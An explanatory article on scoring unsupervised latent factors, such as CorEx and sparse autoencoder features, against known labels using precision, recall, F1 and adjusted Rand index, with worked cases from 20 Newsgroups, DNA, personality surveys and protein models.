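# Testing what unsupervised latent factors mean by scoring them against known labels

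## What latent factors are and how a match with a label is counted

A latent factor, or latent, is a variable that a method computes from data without a specification of what it should represent. Psychologists use latent factors to summarise questionnaires, biologists use them to summarise gene activity, and neural network researchers use them to break a network's internal state into pieces. The method produces one unnamed column of numbers for each latent.

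One way to name latent factors is to compare them with categories people already use. In *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) applied their method, Correlation Explanation (CorEx), to 4,170 genetic markers from 952 people, with no information on where anyone came from. One latent factor exactly separated the people from Oceania from everyone else. Others almost exactly separated Native Americans, people from sub-Saharan Africa, and people by gender. Region and gender were the labels here, where a label is a known yes-or-no property of an item that the method was not given as a training target. The test treats each latent factor as a detector for a label and counts how often the two agree.

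### Why a latent has no given meaning

Engineers train a spam filter on messages marked "spam" or "not spam", so its output stands for spam even when it misclassifies a message. A latent is instead trained without labels to help with a general aim, such as accounting for correlations or rebuilding the input, and that aim isn't defined in terms of newsgroups, chess pieces or proteins.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish features from concepts. A feature (their word for a latent) is a number computed for an input, while a concept is a quality that the input may have or lack. Whether a feature tracks a concept is an empirical question. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, see no guarantee that features will track concepts unless the method's built-in assumptions fit the structure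 of the data. Sometimes more data of the same kind cannot help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two properties always occur together in the training data, no method that only learns to reconstruct its input can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The usual shortcut for interpreting a latent is to sort the items by how strongly they activate it, read the top ten or twenty, and name whatever they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on single neurons of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have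 confidently given the neuron a different meaning depending on which one they used.

The same researchers then asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions (82%), but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%). The samples are small, but patterns were about as common for random directions as for neurons. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of similar sentences, and a pattern in the top ten is therefore evidence of that clustering and hardly any evidence about the neuron.

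Reading the top items has a second weakness, even for latents that look perfectly clean, because it leaves out the items on which the latent should have fired but did not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected texts that activate a latent, had a language model write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones activated it. Of 1,347 latents with very good interpretability scores, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human raters called 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that activated the latent, so poor imitations do not explain the misses. The share among all latents could well differ from 6%, because the researchers had first dropped most of the latents they sampled, including any that stopped responding when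 the latent's example texts were shortened.

### CorEx: latents that account for correlations

CorEx starts from a table in which each row is an item and each column a variable, for instance posts and words. It relies on entropy, written $H$, which measures in bits how uncertain a variable is. A word that appears in every post has an entropy of 0 bits, and a word that appears in exactly half of them has 1 bit. The total correlation of $n$ variables is the sum of their single entropies minus their joint entropy:

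$$TC(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X_1, \dots, X_n)$$

Total correlation is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Suppose three words always appear together, in half of the posts. Their individual entropies add up to 3 bits, but knowing whether one word appears in a post tells you whether the other two do, so their joint entropy is only 1 bit. The total correlation is the difference, 2 bits.

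Conditioning on a latent $Y$ means computing the same quantity separately among the items for which $Y$ is on and those for which it is off, and averaging the two results in proportion to the size of the groups. In the example, a latent that is on for the posts with the three words leaves no uncertainty inside either group, and the total correlation drops from 2 bits to 0. Real words behave more loosely. "Puck" and "goalie" occur together largely because both turn up in posts about hockey, and among hockey posts alone the presence of one may be a poor guide to the presence of the other. CorEx searches for the $Y$ that brings about the largest drop:

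$$TC(X;Y) = TC(X) - TC(X \mid Y)$$

The "explanation" in the method's name means only that the observed variables become statistically independent given the latents, as Ver Steeg (2017) states in *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*.

The original version of CorEx learns many latents at once and assigns each variable to one of them. Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran it on a personality survey with fifty statements and about ten thousand respondents. It sorted the statements into five groups, which exactly matched the five traits the survey's designers meant to measure. In all the paper's experiments, a latent takes two values. CorEx gives each item a probability for each value, typically close to 0 or 1, so turning a latent into a yes or no takes little extra work.

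The search favours whatever is most redundant in the data. Words can be redundant because they share a topic or because one person pastes the same signature under every post. Some of the newsgroup latents came from such signatures.

### Sparse autoencoders: latents that rebuild a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), in the use that recurs most often here, starts from a model that somebody has already trained. As a language model processes text, it computes for each token (a word or a piece of one) a long list of numbers, the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. The single entries of that list often have no clean meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that models represent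 more properties than they have neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover such directions. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

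The encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into $m$ numbers, the activations of $m$ latents. The function $\sigma$ is often the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which are learned directions. Each column's weight is the activation of the corresponding latent. The dictionary size $m$ is usually much larger than the number of entries in $\mathbf{x}$.

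All the parameters come from training on a loss with two terms, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write in essentially this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activation, which pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. The researcher sets the strength of this penalty with $\alpha$. Some later designs drop the second term and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

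Dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to about 34 million latents for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents had an activation above zero. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, but that still leaves more than ten million to name.

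A latent *fires* on an item when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Klotz and colleagues set the threshold at zero, and so does *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores SAE latents on artificial data.

### Latents of data and latents of a model

CorEx worked directly on DNA markers, so the match with Oceania shows that, in that sample of people, certain markers vary together in a way that lines up with region. An SAE works on vectors that a model computed while processing text. If one of its latents matches the label "Arabic script", the match supports the claim that the model's activations contain a direction that tracks Arabic script. Whether a match describes the data or a model depends on the input, not the method. Peng and colleagues mention early SAEs that researchers trained directly on images, with latents that picked out edges. Those latents describe images, just as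 the CorEx latents describe DNA.

The claim about the model is more interesting and can be wrong in more ways. Patterns in the text leave traces in the activations, and an SAE may pick up a trace that the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues note that their own latents could in theory reflect only structure in the training data, so they check whether the latents affect the model's output. They also find a latent in a second model that has a correlation of 0.91 with their Arabic latent. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the latent, because both models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting values.

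A missing match is also ambiguous. Tian and colleagues stress that an SAE latent is a learned approximation of the model, not a component of it. If a latent doesn't activate on an item that has the label, the model may still represent the property, and the SAE may have failed to capture it.

### The four counts

Take a collection of 1,000 posts, of which 50 carry some label, say "hockey". A latent fires on 40 posts, and 30 of those carry the label. Every post falls into one of four cells:

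| | Label present | Label absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 30 true positives | 10 false positives | 40 |
| Latent silent | 20 false negatives | 940 true negatives | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of the items on which the latent fires that carry the label: 30/40 = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the items carrying the label on which the latent fires: 30/50 = 0.60. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

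$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs. A latent that fired on a single hockey post and nothing else would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02. Their ordinary average is 0.51, but their harmonic mean, the F1, is 0.04.

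The *base rate* is the share of all items that carry the label, here 50/1,000 = 0.05. A latent that fired on 40 posts at random would include about two hockey posts, for a precision of about 0.05, so 0.75 is fifteen times the rate expected by chance. The ratio can be much larger for rare labels. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data of Bricken and colleagues but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent is active, a precision about 600 times the base rate. Precision also depends on the threshold, rising from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Recall is less impressive, because the latent misses some instances of the common Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead.

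The names of these scores vary between papers. Bricken and colleagues speak of specificity and sensitivity where this terminology has precision and recall (in medical statistics "specificity" is something else again). Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "recall" and "precision" the other way round, because they treat the label as the prediction and the firing as the truth. F1 comes out the same either way. Their own example shows why one score is not enough. A neuron fires on the pictures of two dogs and a cat, and stays silent on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the terms used here, four candidate labels score as follows:

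| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

If a factor is active on pets, precision alone is not enough to distinguish the label "pet" from "animal". Reading the items with the highest activations has this limit because it measures only precision. Recall is also insufficient by itself, since it cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat".

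Recall is the harder of the two to measure. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring it for their latents because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. A fully labeled dataset provides such a collection, but only for the labels that somebody thought to record.

With these definitions in place, the test has seven steps:

1. Train the latents without the labels.
2. Choose the labels, and the unit to score (a post, a token, a chessboard).
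3. Set a threshold that turns each activation into firing or silence.
4. Fill in the four counts for each latent and label, and compute a score.
5. Pair latents with labels, and call a pair a *match* if its score passes a stated level.
6. Compare the matches with what chance or an untrained model would produce.
7. Look for confounds, meaning things that occur together with the label and could themselves be what makes the latent fire.

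## A worked case: finding newsgroups, authors and image posts without labels

Ver Steeg and Galstyan applied much of this procedure to CorEx, using posts from Usenet, an early network of public message boards called newsgroups. Their collection, 20 Newsgroups, holds posts made to twenty boards in 1993, including sci.crypt (cryptography), misc.forsale (second-hand sales) and talk.politics.mideast. It suits the test because every post already records its board and sender, which can serve as labels.

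### From posts to 326 latents

The version in this experiment has 18,846 posts. Ver Steeg and Galstyan removed headers, footers and quoted replies, which make the newsgroup too easy to identify, so that CorEx would have to rely on language. They counted any unbroken run of letters as a word, ignored capitals and apostrophes, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words. They ignored word order and recorded, for each of the top thousand words, whether it was absent from a post, present, or present more often than average. For the other nine thousand, they recorded only whether the word was present.

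The researchers then ran CorEx with 100 latents, which sorted the vocabulary into 100 large groups of words. They discarded those latents, kept the groups, and ran CorEx again inside each group, which produced 326 latents in total. On top of these they added layers of 50, 10 and 1 latents, each summarising the layer below.

They compared the results with three kinds of label: the newsgroup of a post, its broad category (all the boards with "comp" in their name, for instance) and its author. Most latents fired on around 1% of the posts. The clearest matches were these:

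| The latent fires on | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures encoded as text | image post | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Posts by G. Banks, D. Medin or B. Beauchaine (one latent each) | author | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Comic books for sale | misc.forsale | 1.00 | not given |
| Armenia and Turkey | talk.politics.mideast | nearly perfect | not given |
| Cryptography | sci.crypt | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The image latent is the easiest to understand. People shared pictures by converting them into long strings of characters. When only runs of letters count as words, each string is cut at every digit and symbol, leaving short fragments that appear together in image posts and hardly anywhere else. A sound file or program encoded in the same way would presumably leave similar fragments, so "encoded file" may describe the latent as well as "image" does. Ver Steeg and Galstyan also didn't include image posts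 among the three kinds of label they set out to compare, and they don't explain how they identified those posts.

The comic-book latent fired only in misc.forsale, even though people also discussed comics on other boards, so "comics" is too broad a name for it and "for sale" is far too broad. A latent for used cars, concert tickets or one seller's price list, reposted every week, could also have a precision of 1.00 against misc.forsale. Precision shows where the latent fires, and the rest of the interpretation comes from reading the posts.

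### Why most latents could not match a newsgroup

The sci.crypt result is the only one in which both precision and recall are imperfect. The group has 991 posts, according to Hugging Face's *20 Newsgroups* dataset page. A recall of 55% means that the latent fired on about 545 of them. Its precision was 90%, so it fired about 606 times in total, including about 61 times on posts in other newsgroups. The F1 is 0.68. The latent fired on 3.2% of the collection, roughly three times the rate of a typical latent.

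A typical latent could not have done nearly as well. One percent of 18,846 posts is 188, so even if all 188 belonged to sci.crypt, the latent would have covered only 19% of that group.

The limit holds for any latent and any label. Let $N$ be the number of items, $P$ the number that carry the label, $F$ the number on which the latent fires, and $TP$ the number of hits. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{P} = \frac{TP}{F} \times \frac{F}{P} = \text{precision} \times \frac{F/N}{P/N}$$

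Here $F/N$ is the firing rate and $P/N$ is the base rate. Precision is at most 1, so

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{\text{firing rate}}{\text{base rate}}$$

The same reasoning in the other direction caps precision at the base rate divided by the firing rate, which matters when the label is rarer than the firing. A perfect match needs the two rates to be equal. The table gives the best possible scores for a latent that fires on 188 posts:

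| Label | Posts with the label | Highest precision | Highest recall | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five "comp" newsgroups | 4,891 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| sci.crypt | 991 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| One fifth of talk.politics.mideast | 188 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An author with 50 posts | 50 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The row for talk.politics.mideast describes a real case. Ver Steeg and Galstyan report that discussions of Armenia and Turkey make up a fifth of that board, or 188 of its 940 posts. A latent that fired on exactly those posts would detect its real subject perfectly but have a recall of 0.20 against the only available label.

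The ceiling largely explains which matches were perfect. Image posts and single authors are small categories, about the size that these latents could cover, while a newsgroup makes up about 5% of the collection. Ver Steeg and Galstyan said they reported precision because most latents were clearly sub-topics of a newsgroup, so they did not expect high recall. This is a fair reason not to penalize a latent for low recall, but a weaker reason to omit recall, because a latent at its ceiling and one far below it may have the same precision. The sci.crypt latent had a ceiling of 0.61 and reached 0.55.

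### How three authors matched perfectly

One latent fired on every post by Gordon Banks and on nobody else's, but it mostly detected a quotation rather than his writing style. Banks closed every post with the same quotation, which begins "Skepticism is the chastity of the intellect", and Medin and Beauchaine also had long signature quotations. In their appendix, Ver Steeg and Galstyan attribute the author matches to these signatures, which had survived the removal of footers.

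They had used a ready-made filter from scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. The code in a later release, in *twenty_newsgroups.py*, shows how signatures can remain in posts after filtering. The function searches upwards from the end of a post for the first line that is blank or consists only of hyphens, and deletes everything from that line down. This works for a signature in a single block. If the signature has a blank line in the middle, the part above that line stays. If it sits between two rows of hyphens, the function deletes only the bottom row and leaves the whole signature in place. The developers note that the filters for footers and quotations "are not always correct".

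A separate filter deletes lines that start with ">" or "|", the usual marks of quoted text. When someone replied to Banks and quoted his signature, this filter removed the copy. The quotation in it therefore tended to remain only in Banks's own posts, which probably made the match with the author label closer than in the raw data.

CorEx searches for redundancy, so it easily picks up a pasted quotation. If ten rare words appear together in 0.5% of posts and nowhere else, each has an entropy of about 0.045 bits. Nine of the ten are redundant, so their total correlation is about 0.41 bits, and one latent accounts for all of it. Words about a subject appear together much less consistently, because people writing about encryption don't use the same ten words every time.

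Ver Steeg and Galstyan did check one alternative explanation. The author latents did not fire on posts that merely mentioned the author's name. Three accounts of what the Banks latent detects make different predictions about such posts:

| Post | Name | Signature | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else mentions Banks | fires | silent | silent |
| Banks writes, with the quotation | fires | fires | fires |
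| Banks writes, without the quotation | silent | silent | fires |
| Someone else uses the quotation | silent | fires | silent |

The check covers the first row and rules out a latent that responds to the name alone. It cannot show whether the latent responds to the signature or the style, because in either case the latent would be inactive in that row. Posts matching the third row would distinguish the two, but Banks always included the quotation, so the collection has none.

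Anyone can spot the signature by reading the latent's words, because in this version of CorEx each latent depends only on its own list of words. An SAE latent has no such list, so the same mistake is harder to catch.

The problem also affects the newsgroup labels, because a method that detects a frequent poster also detects, to some extent, the newsgroup where that person posts. The developers who added the filters around 2013 had this in mind.

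The scikit-learn change note *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text* explains that signature blocks often identify the person posting, "which in turn identifies the group". Removing headers, signatures and quotations noticeably lowered the accuracy of every classifier tested.

Text collections commonly contain wording specific to one author, and signatures are an extreme case. In *Authorless Topic Models*, Thompson and Mimno (2018) trained topic models, which learn groups of words that tend to occur together, on 1,206 science fiction novels and on some 52,000 opinions from the supreme courts of the fifty US states. Between 30% and 50% of the topics mostly tracked a known author or court. One topic had "robot", "robots", "andrew" and "human" among its top words and could pass for a general topic about artificial intelligence, but it came largely from Isaac Asimov's writing. Mistaking an author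 for a subject in this way is the reverse of the mistake in the Banks case. Thompson and Mimno identified such topics by removing the main author's text and measuring how much the topic's vocabulary changed.

### How much weight the newsgroup scores can bear

Ver Steeg and Galstyan pooled the posts that researchers normally divide into a training set and a test set, because their method was unsupervised. CorEx had no labels to memorise, but it could still have picked up combinations of words that happened to occur in these particular posts. Only new posts would show whether a latent still fires in the right places. They would not have revealed that the latent for Banks was detecting his signature, though. The standard split is by date, and Banks used the quotation throughout, so the latent would have passed on the later posts as well.

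The examples are also a selection. The text describes eight latents that agree well with something recognisable, but gives no count of how many of the 326 reach any particular precision. All eight ranked among the top twenty by a normalised measure of how much correlation each latent explains, which does not use the labels. At least eight of the twenty strongest latents therefore had a clear interpretation. Readers could also explore the full hierarchy in an online viewer. But one would expect pasted signatures and encoded files to appear among the strongest latents, so the success rate in the top twenty is a poor guide to the other 306.

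The researchers also did not report the precision expected by chance. This hardly matters for the best newsgroup matches. A latent that fired on 188 random posts would pick up about ten from sci.crypt, a precision of 0.05, and choosing whichever of the twenty newsgroups matched it best would raise that only to about 0.08. Chance matters more for the broad categories. The five "comp" boards make up 26% of the posts, so a precision of 0.30 would be only slightly above the base rate for "comp" but nearly six times the base rate for sci.crypt.

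Two of the paper's reviewers asked for comparisons with other methods on the larger datasets. Ver Steeg and Galstyan replied that no competitive method existed for the task. In a survey of fifteen techniques for learning trees of latent factors, only one had handled a problem with 100 samples and 10,000 variables, and the newsgroup data had more than a hundred times as many entries. This explains the missing comparisons with methods that learn whole trees, but not those with simpler methods, such as an ordinary topic model, which other researchers later ran on the same collection.

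### The DNA and personality tests

For the DNA data, Ver Steeg and Galstyan used a score with a correction for chance built in. The Rand index compares two ways of sorting the same items into groups. It goes through every pair of items and counts how often the two sortings agree on whether the pair belongs together. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected from random groups of the same sizes:

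$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}$$

On the adjusted Rand index (ARI), a perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores 0 on average. The adjustment makes a large difference when labels are rare. The hockey latent from the worked example above, with 30 true positives, 10 false positives, 20 false negatives and 940 true negatives, has a plain Rand index of 0.94, but a latent that never fired would get 0.90. Their ARIs are 0.63 and 0.

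The ARI also doesn't depend on which value of a latent counts as "on". This suits CorEx, whose latents have two interchangeable values. A latent that is on for everyone except people from Oceania separates the same two groups as one that is on only for them. But a single score doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. A latent that was on for 188 posts, all from one newsgroup of 1,000, would have an ARI of only 0.29 despite its perfect precision, so the score would have made most of the newsgroup latents look like failures.

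In the published version of the paper, Ver Steeg and Galstyan report ARIs on the DNA data of 1.00 for Oceania, 0.99 for the Americas and 0.95 for gender. Eight latents are labelled sub-Saharan Africa, with scores from 0.52 to 0.99. The lowest score for a labelled latent is 0.51, for a broad "East" category that includes China, Japan, Oceania and the Americas. As with the newsgroups, the figure shows labels only for latents that substantially match one.

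The personality test is a different kind of comparison because the items being grouped are the survey statements, not the people who answered them. CorEx's five groups exactly matched the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness), which amounts to an ARI of 1. This shows that CorEx recovered the test designers' grouping of the statements from the answers. It doesn't show that a latent is active for extraverts, because nobody had independent labels for who was extraverted.

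Ver Steeg and Galstyan also tried a range of standard clustering methods on the same answers. They specified five groups for each of these methods, but not for CorEx. None of the standard methods recovered the traits exactly. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals, came closest, and they suggest that it fell short because traits such as extraversion and agreeableness are correlated. Of the three experiments on real data, this is the only one in which they compared CorEx with other methods.

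### What later work on CorEx measured

Reing, Kale and colleagues came closest to repeating the newsgroup test under stricter conditions in *Toward Interpretable Topic Discovery via Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016). They trained CorEx with 40 first-layer latents on the standard training set, picked the latent whose word list contained terms such as "Jesus" and "Christian", and scored it on the test set as a detector for soc.religion.christian. Its F1 was 0.45, compared with 0.75 for naive Bayes, a simple classifier trained with the labels. Because they chose the latent by its words, not its score, and tested it on new posts, 0.45 is probably a better guide to what an ordinary topic latent can do than the showcase results from 2014.

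Their main interest was in steering the latents. Anchored CorEx lets a user tie chosen words, the anchors, to a latent. It adds a reward for the mutual information $I(X_i;Y_j)$, the amount that anchor word $X_i$ and latent $Y_j$ reveal about each other:

$$\max \; TC(X;Y) + \beta \sum_{(i,j)} I(X_i;Y_j)$$

The sum runs over the chosen pairs of words and latents, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. With "Jesus" and "Christian" as anchors, the F1 for soc.religion.christian rose from 0.45 to 0.55. With "Jesus" alone, it fell slightly from 0.45 to 0.42.

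Anchoring made a larger difference on 1,237 hospital discharge summaries that clinicians had labeled with obesity and fifteen related conditions. Without anchors, CorEx found no latent that was clearly about obesity or obstructive sleep apnea, whatever number of latents the researchers tried. They scored the latents by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher value than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. An anchor raised the AUC for obesity from 0.60 to 0.76. For sleep apnea, one anchor lowered it from 0.69 to 0.55, and adding a second raised it to 0.83. Obesity is a major risk factor for sleep apnea, so terms for the two conditions occur together, but CorEx assigns each word to only one latent, so a term used for one condition could not also count toward the other. A match with an anchored latent is weaker evidence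 of discovery than a match with an unanchored one, because the user has already supplied part of the answer.

In *Anchored Correlation Explanation*, Gallagher, Reing and colleagues (2016) evaluated whole sets of latents instead of naming single ones. They compared CorEx with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model, on newsgroup posts, disaster reports and the hospital summaries. They fed all the latents to a classifier and measured how well it predicted the labels on held-out documents. They also assigned each document to its most probable latent and measured how uniform the labels were within each group. Averaged over thirty runs, CorEx did as well as LDA or better on classification and produced groups with more uniform labels. The classification score can be high even when no single latent matches a label, because the classifier can combine many latents.

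In the same paper, Gallagher and colleagues removed duplicate retweets before running CorEx on tweets about the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, because the method detects redundancy and copied messages contain a lot of it. Removing duplicates would have helped with the newsgroups too.

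## Choosing the labels and the unit to be scored

The newsgroup posts came with labels, but for most data somebody has to find or make them, and then decide whether to count agreement per document, word or some other unit. These decisions can change a latent's score from nearly 0 to 1 even though the latent itself stays the same.

### Where labels come from

Metadata such as a post's newsgroup exist before anyone trains a latent, so nobody can adjust them to suit the results. But people recorded them for other purposes, and mistakes in them can last for years. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) describes a popular test in which an algorithm is given a record of which American college football teams played each other and has to recover their conferences. The games come from one season and the conference labels from another.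 An algorithm that grouped the teams perfectly by their schedules would be marked wrong on any team that switched conferences between the two seasons.

A program can compute some labels from the item itself, such as the format of a file, the position of the pieces on a chessboard or the type of amino acid at each place in a protein. These labels have no gaps and very few errors if the program's input is sound. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE latents of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They labeled helices and strands with DSSP, a program that identifies these shapes from a protein's structure. They acknowledge that some of the structures were Boltz-1's predictions, so the labels were not fully independent of the model.

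Experts can label properties that no simple rule captures, but they work slowly. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that curators had entered only about 350 motifs (short functional patterns) in the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database by 2025, because identifying each one takes laborious experiments. In a database like this, a label is often missing just because nobody has looked for the property.

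Ordinary people can label what they see in a picture, such as a bird's markings or the type of scene, but their categories follow everyday usage. Färber, Günnemann and colleagues (2010), in *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings*, give the example of "fruit", which often means something different to a shopper and a botanist. A latent that tracked the botanical category would score worse against the shopper's labels than against the botanist's, although neither category is wrong.

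Language models can easily propose labels for almost anything, but the proposals need checking. Jedryszek and Crook had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a one-sentence description of each latent, then tested the descriptions for 17 latents against the protein sequences, expert annotations and DSSP labels. All 17 were right about which amino acids the latent fired on. Of the 16 whose claims about the surroundings could be tested, only 11 held up. One latent was described as firing on leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix, but its firings were no more common at helix ends than leucine and isoleucine are in general. Two of the five failures rest on only four and seven firings in the claimed surroundings, too few to refute the descriptions.

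### What counts as one item

A newsgroup label applies to a whole post, but an SAE latent has a separate activation for every token. Suppose each hockey post is 200 tokens long and contains the word "goalie" once, and a latent fires only on that word. If a researcher copies the label "hockey" onto every token of those posts, the latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/200, or 0.005. If the researcher scores whole posts instead, and counts the latent as firing on a post when it fires on any token in it, recall is 1. In images, per-pixel recall is low for the same reason when the label "dog" covers every pixel of the animal and the latent fires only on the ears.

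Pooling tokens into posts creates a different distortion, because long posts contain more tokens that could activate the latent. A latent that fired on a random 1% of tokens would fire at least once in 18% of 20-token posts and 87% of 200-token posts. It would therefore look like a weak detector for any newsgroup whose members wrote long posts.

The unit also affects how much evidence there seems to be. Jedryszek and Crook had 196,175 amino acids, but neighbors in the same protein are far from independent, and fifty firings in one protein may provide little more evidence than one firing. So they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole proteins.

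### InterPLM: precision per amino acid, recall per domain

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, had to choose which unit to score in proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a domain is a stretch of that chain that forms a distinct structural or functional unit. A protein language model treats the amino acids as tokens and learns to predict hidden ones from the rest of the chain. Simon and Zou trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each layer of the smallest version of one such model, ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 neurons.

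Their labels came from Swiss-Prot, the curator-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. They sampled 50,000 proteins, transferred the annotations to individual amino acids, and split the proteins equally into validation and test sets. They kept a label if it covered more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 amino acids in the validation set, which left 433 labels for binding sites, structural patterns, functional domains and other properties.

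One latent fired on two particular positions in tyrosine recombinase domains and nowhere else. The test half had 45 of these domains, and the latent fired in all of them. Yet the domains are so long that its recall per amino acid was 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou decided to use a different unit for each half of the score:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firing amino acids inside labeled domains}}{\text{all firing amino acids}}$$

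$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{labeled domains with at least one firing}}{\text{all labeled domains}}$$

With this domain-adjusted recall, the latent gets 1.0 on both measures. The adjustment is sensible, but it makes high recall easy to achieve, since one firing anywhere in a domain is enough to count that domain as recalled. When recall is 1, F1 equals $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the precision, so it exceeds 0.5 when $p$ exceeds one third. Simon and Zou set their threshold for a match at an F1 of 0.5, so a latent can match a label even if most of its firings fall outside that label.

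This probably happened with the barrel-shaped domains of TonB-dependent receptors (TBDRs), proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria. Three related latents matched that label. One had an F1 of 0.998 and is a TBDR detector. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also fired on other barrel-shaped proteins. If their recall was 1, their precisions were about 0.66 and 0.44, and "barrel" would be a better name for both.

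A latent counted as matching a label if its F1 for that label was above 0.5 in both halves of the data. Simon and Zou report up to 2,548 matching latents per layer, covering up to 143 labels. When they treated the model's own neurons as latents, they found at most 46 matches per layer, covering at most 15 labels. Part of this gap arises because the SAE had 32 times as many latents as the layer had neurons. It had 55 times as many matches, so an individual latent was less than twice as likely to match as an individual neuron. The wider range of labels is more impressive, though a larger dictionary also gives each label more chances to be matched.

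As a control, they shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight and bias arrays and trained new SAEs on the result. None of the new latents matched a Swiss-Prot label, which is good evidence that the original matches depended on something ESM-2 had learned. Hundreds of the new latents did each match a single type of amino acid, which an SAE can recover from a model that has learned nothing because the type is already present in the input.

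The preprint's count has since changed. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 latents for ESM-2. The revised abstract of *InterPLM* mentions only "thousands" and adds that a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 captured substantially more concepts than the 8-million-parameter version.

### Missing, coarse and nested labels

Even a perfect latent can get a poor score from imperfect labels. In the examples below, 100 domains of some kind exist, and the latent makes no mistakes about the thing it detects:

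| Labels | Latent fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | all 100 domains | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Missing: curators recorded only 80 | all 100 domains | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Coarse: one label for ten equal subtypes | one subtype (10 domains) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Nested: a subtype with 60 domains | that subtype | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nested: the whole kind, with all 100 | the same subtype | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

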